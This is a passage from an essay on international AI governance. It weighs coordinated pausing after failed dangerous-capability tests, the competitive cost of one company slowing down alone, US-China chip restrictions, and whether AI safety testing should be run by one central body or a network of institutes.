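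*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes how a group of companies might do this. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the others, once notified, would pause related work. They would then study the problem, add safeguards and resume only when the model met agreed safety thresholds. The plan relies on the shared testing methods that the network is developing. Without them, a company could avoid a pause by choosing an easier test or giving the model fewer attempts.

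A failed test at least gives companies something definite to respond to, but there is no agreed unit for the speed of AI progress in general. A group could track the computing power that companies use for training, the share of research that AI systems do, or the time between major models, but companies can easily get around each of these measures. A company limited in computing power can look for more efficient methods, and one that must wait between releases can keep improving a model in private.

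Elon Musk, responding to Amodei, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but do little about accidents inside the companies, which are among the risks Apollo wants evaluators to watch for.

The main obstacle is what a company loses by slowing down alone. Suppose the leading company is 12 months ahead and decides to work at half speed, while its rival continues at full speed. After 24 months, the leader has made 12 months' worth of progress and gained 12 months for safety work. The rival has made 24 months' worth and has caught up. The result is the same for any speed:

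*Time gained for safety = lead lost to the rival*

A leader can therefore gain no more time than its initial lead, unless the rival slows down too. The rival might slow somewhat if it had been copying the leader's methods. That helps explain why Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on advanced chips for China, better protection against theft, and measures against copying models by training on their answers.

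These conditions make the proposal much less attractive to China. The Montreal Protocol offered developing countries money and later deadlines, whereas Amodei's plan would deny China equipment first and ask it to slow down later. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb the country's AI development, and that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

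The two governments have since acted accordingly. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, days before Bessent described the understanding on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American companies needed to keep their technological lead. An agreement to keep humans involved has little effect on either side's technological position, whereas an agreement to slow down would affect it directly.

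A voluntary agreement among American companies would require persuading fewer members, but it might break competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The coalition's oil companies didn't face this problem when they shared ways to fix valves, because none of them had to sell less gas.

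The coalition is therefore a poor model for slowing AI development. It worked on measures that governments could take without losing much if others waited. An AI company that slows down bears most of the burden itself, and a competitor can benefit. Unless a government can impose a limit on everyone in its territory, any slowdown is likely to be short or to last no longer than the leading company's head start.

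### One body or many?

Researchers were debating whether AI needed a central institution before most of these groups existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes and found that a central body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work, but could also be slow and brittle. Locking in a bad design might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study, expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead of a single institution.

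AI testing is already fragmented. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* says that governments and companies keep producing principles while developing separate testing methods, which makes it hard to compare results or learn from each other. It proposes a network of institutes that share methods without a central authority, and compares this to the internet. The comparison is imperfect because the institutes would have less reason to comply. A computer has to follow the internet's common rules to connect to it, but an institute that ignores the network's guidance can still publish its results.

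Narrow groups also leave people out. The network has one African member, none from Latin America, and doesn't include India. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* warns that India could end up following rules written elsewhere because it has no body dedicated to testing the models that companies release there. The government announced an institute in January 2025 but was still advertising for a director in May 2026. Without such a body, India can't easily check whether a model that seems safe in English is also safe in Indian languages, so excluding India weakens the tests as well as being unfair.

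Excluded countries can also join rival groups. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If poorer countries get their testing tools and training from only one side, two sets of methods may become established and be hard to reconcile later. The coalition's open membership and project money helped it avoid much of this division, though agreement became harder as it grew.

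When there are many bodies, governments and companies can choose the least demanding one. If Mowshowitz is right about OpenAI, this has already happened with evaluators, since the company cited the looser accord rather than its chief executive's stricter pledge. A central body with the power to set one standard could prevent this. It could also choose the weaker standard for everyone, particularly if it needed the consent of governments that want the companies to move quickly.

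A central body with real powers is unlikely for now. The 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, but Trump told the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the EU's AI law was enough to deal with systems that escape control. The choice for testing and incident reporting is therefore mostly between a narrow group and no group.

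A narrow group can still avoid some of the coalition's mistakes if it sets its rules while it is small. The testing network could require each member to run one common test a year and publish the method and score, with sensitive details removed. It could pay for institutes in poorer countries to take part, and list as observers any members that miss two rounds. Ten members could agree to these rules far more easily than a hundred, and anyone could see from the published results which members had run the tests.
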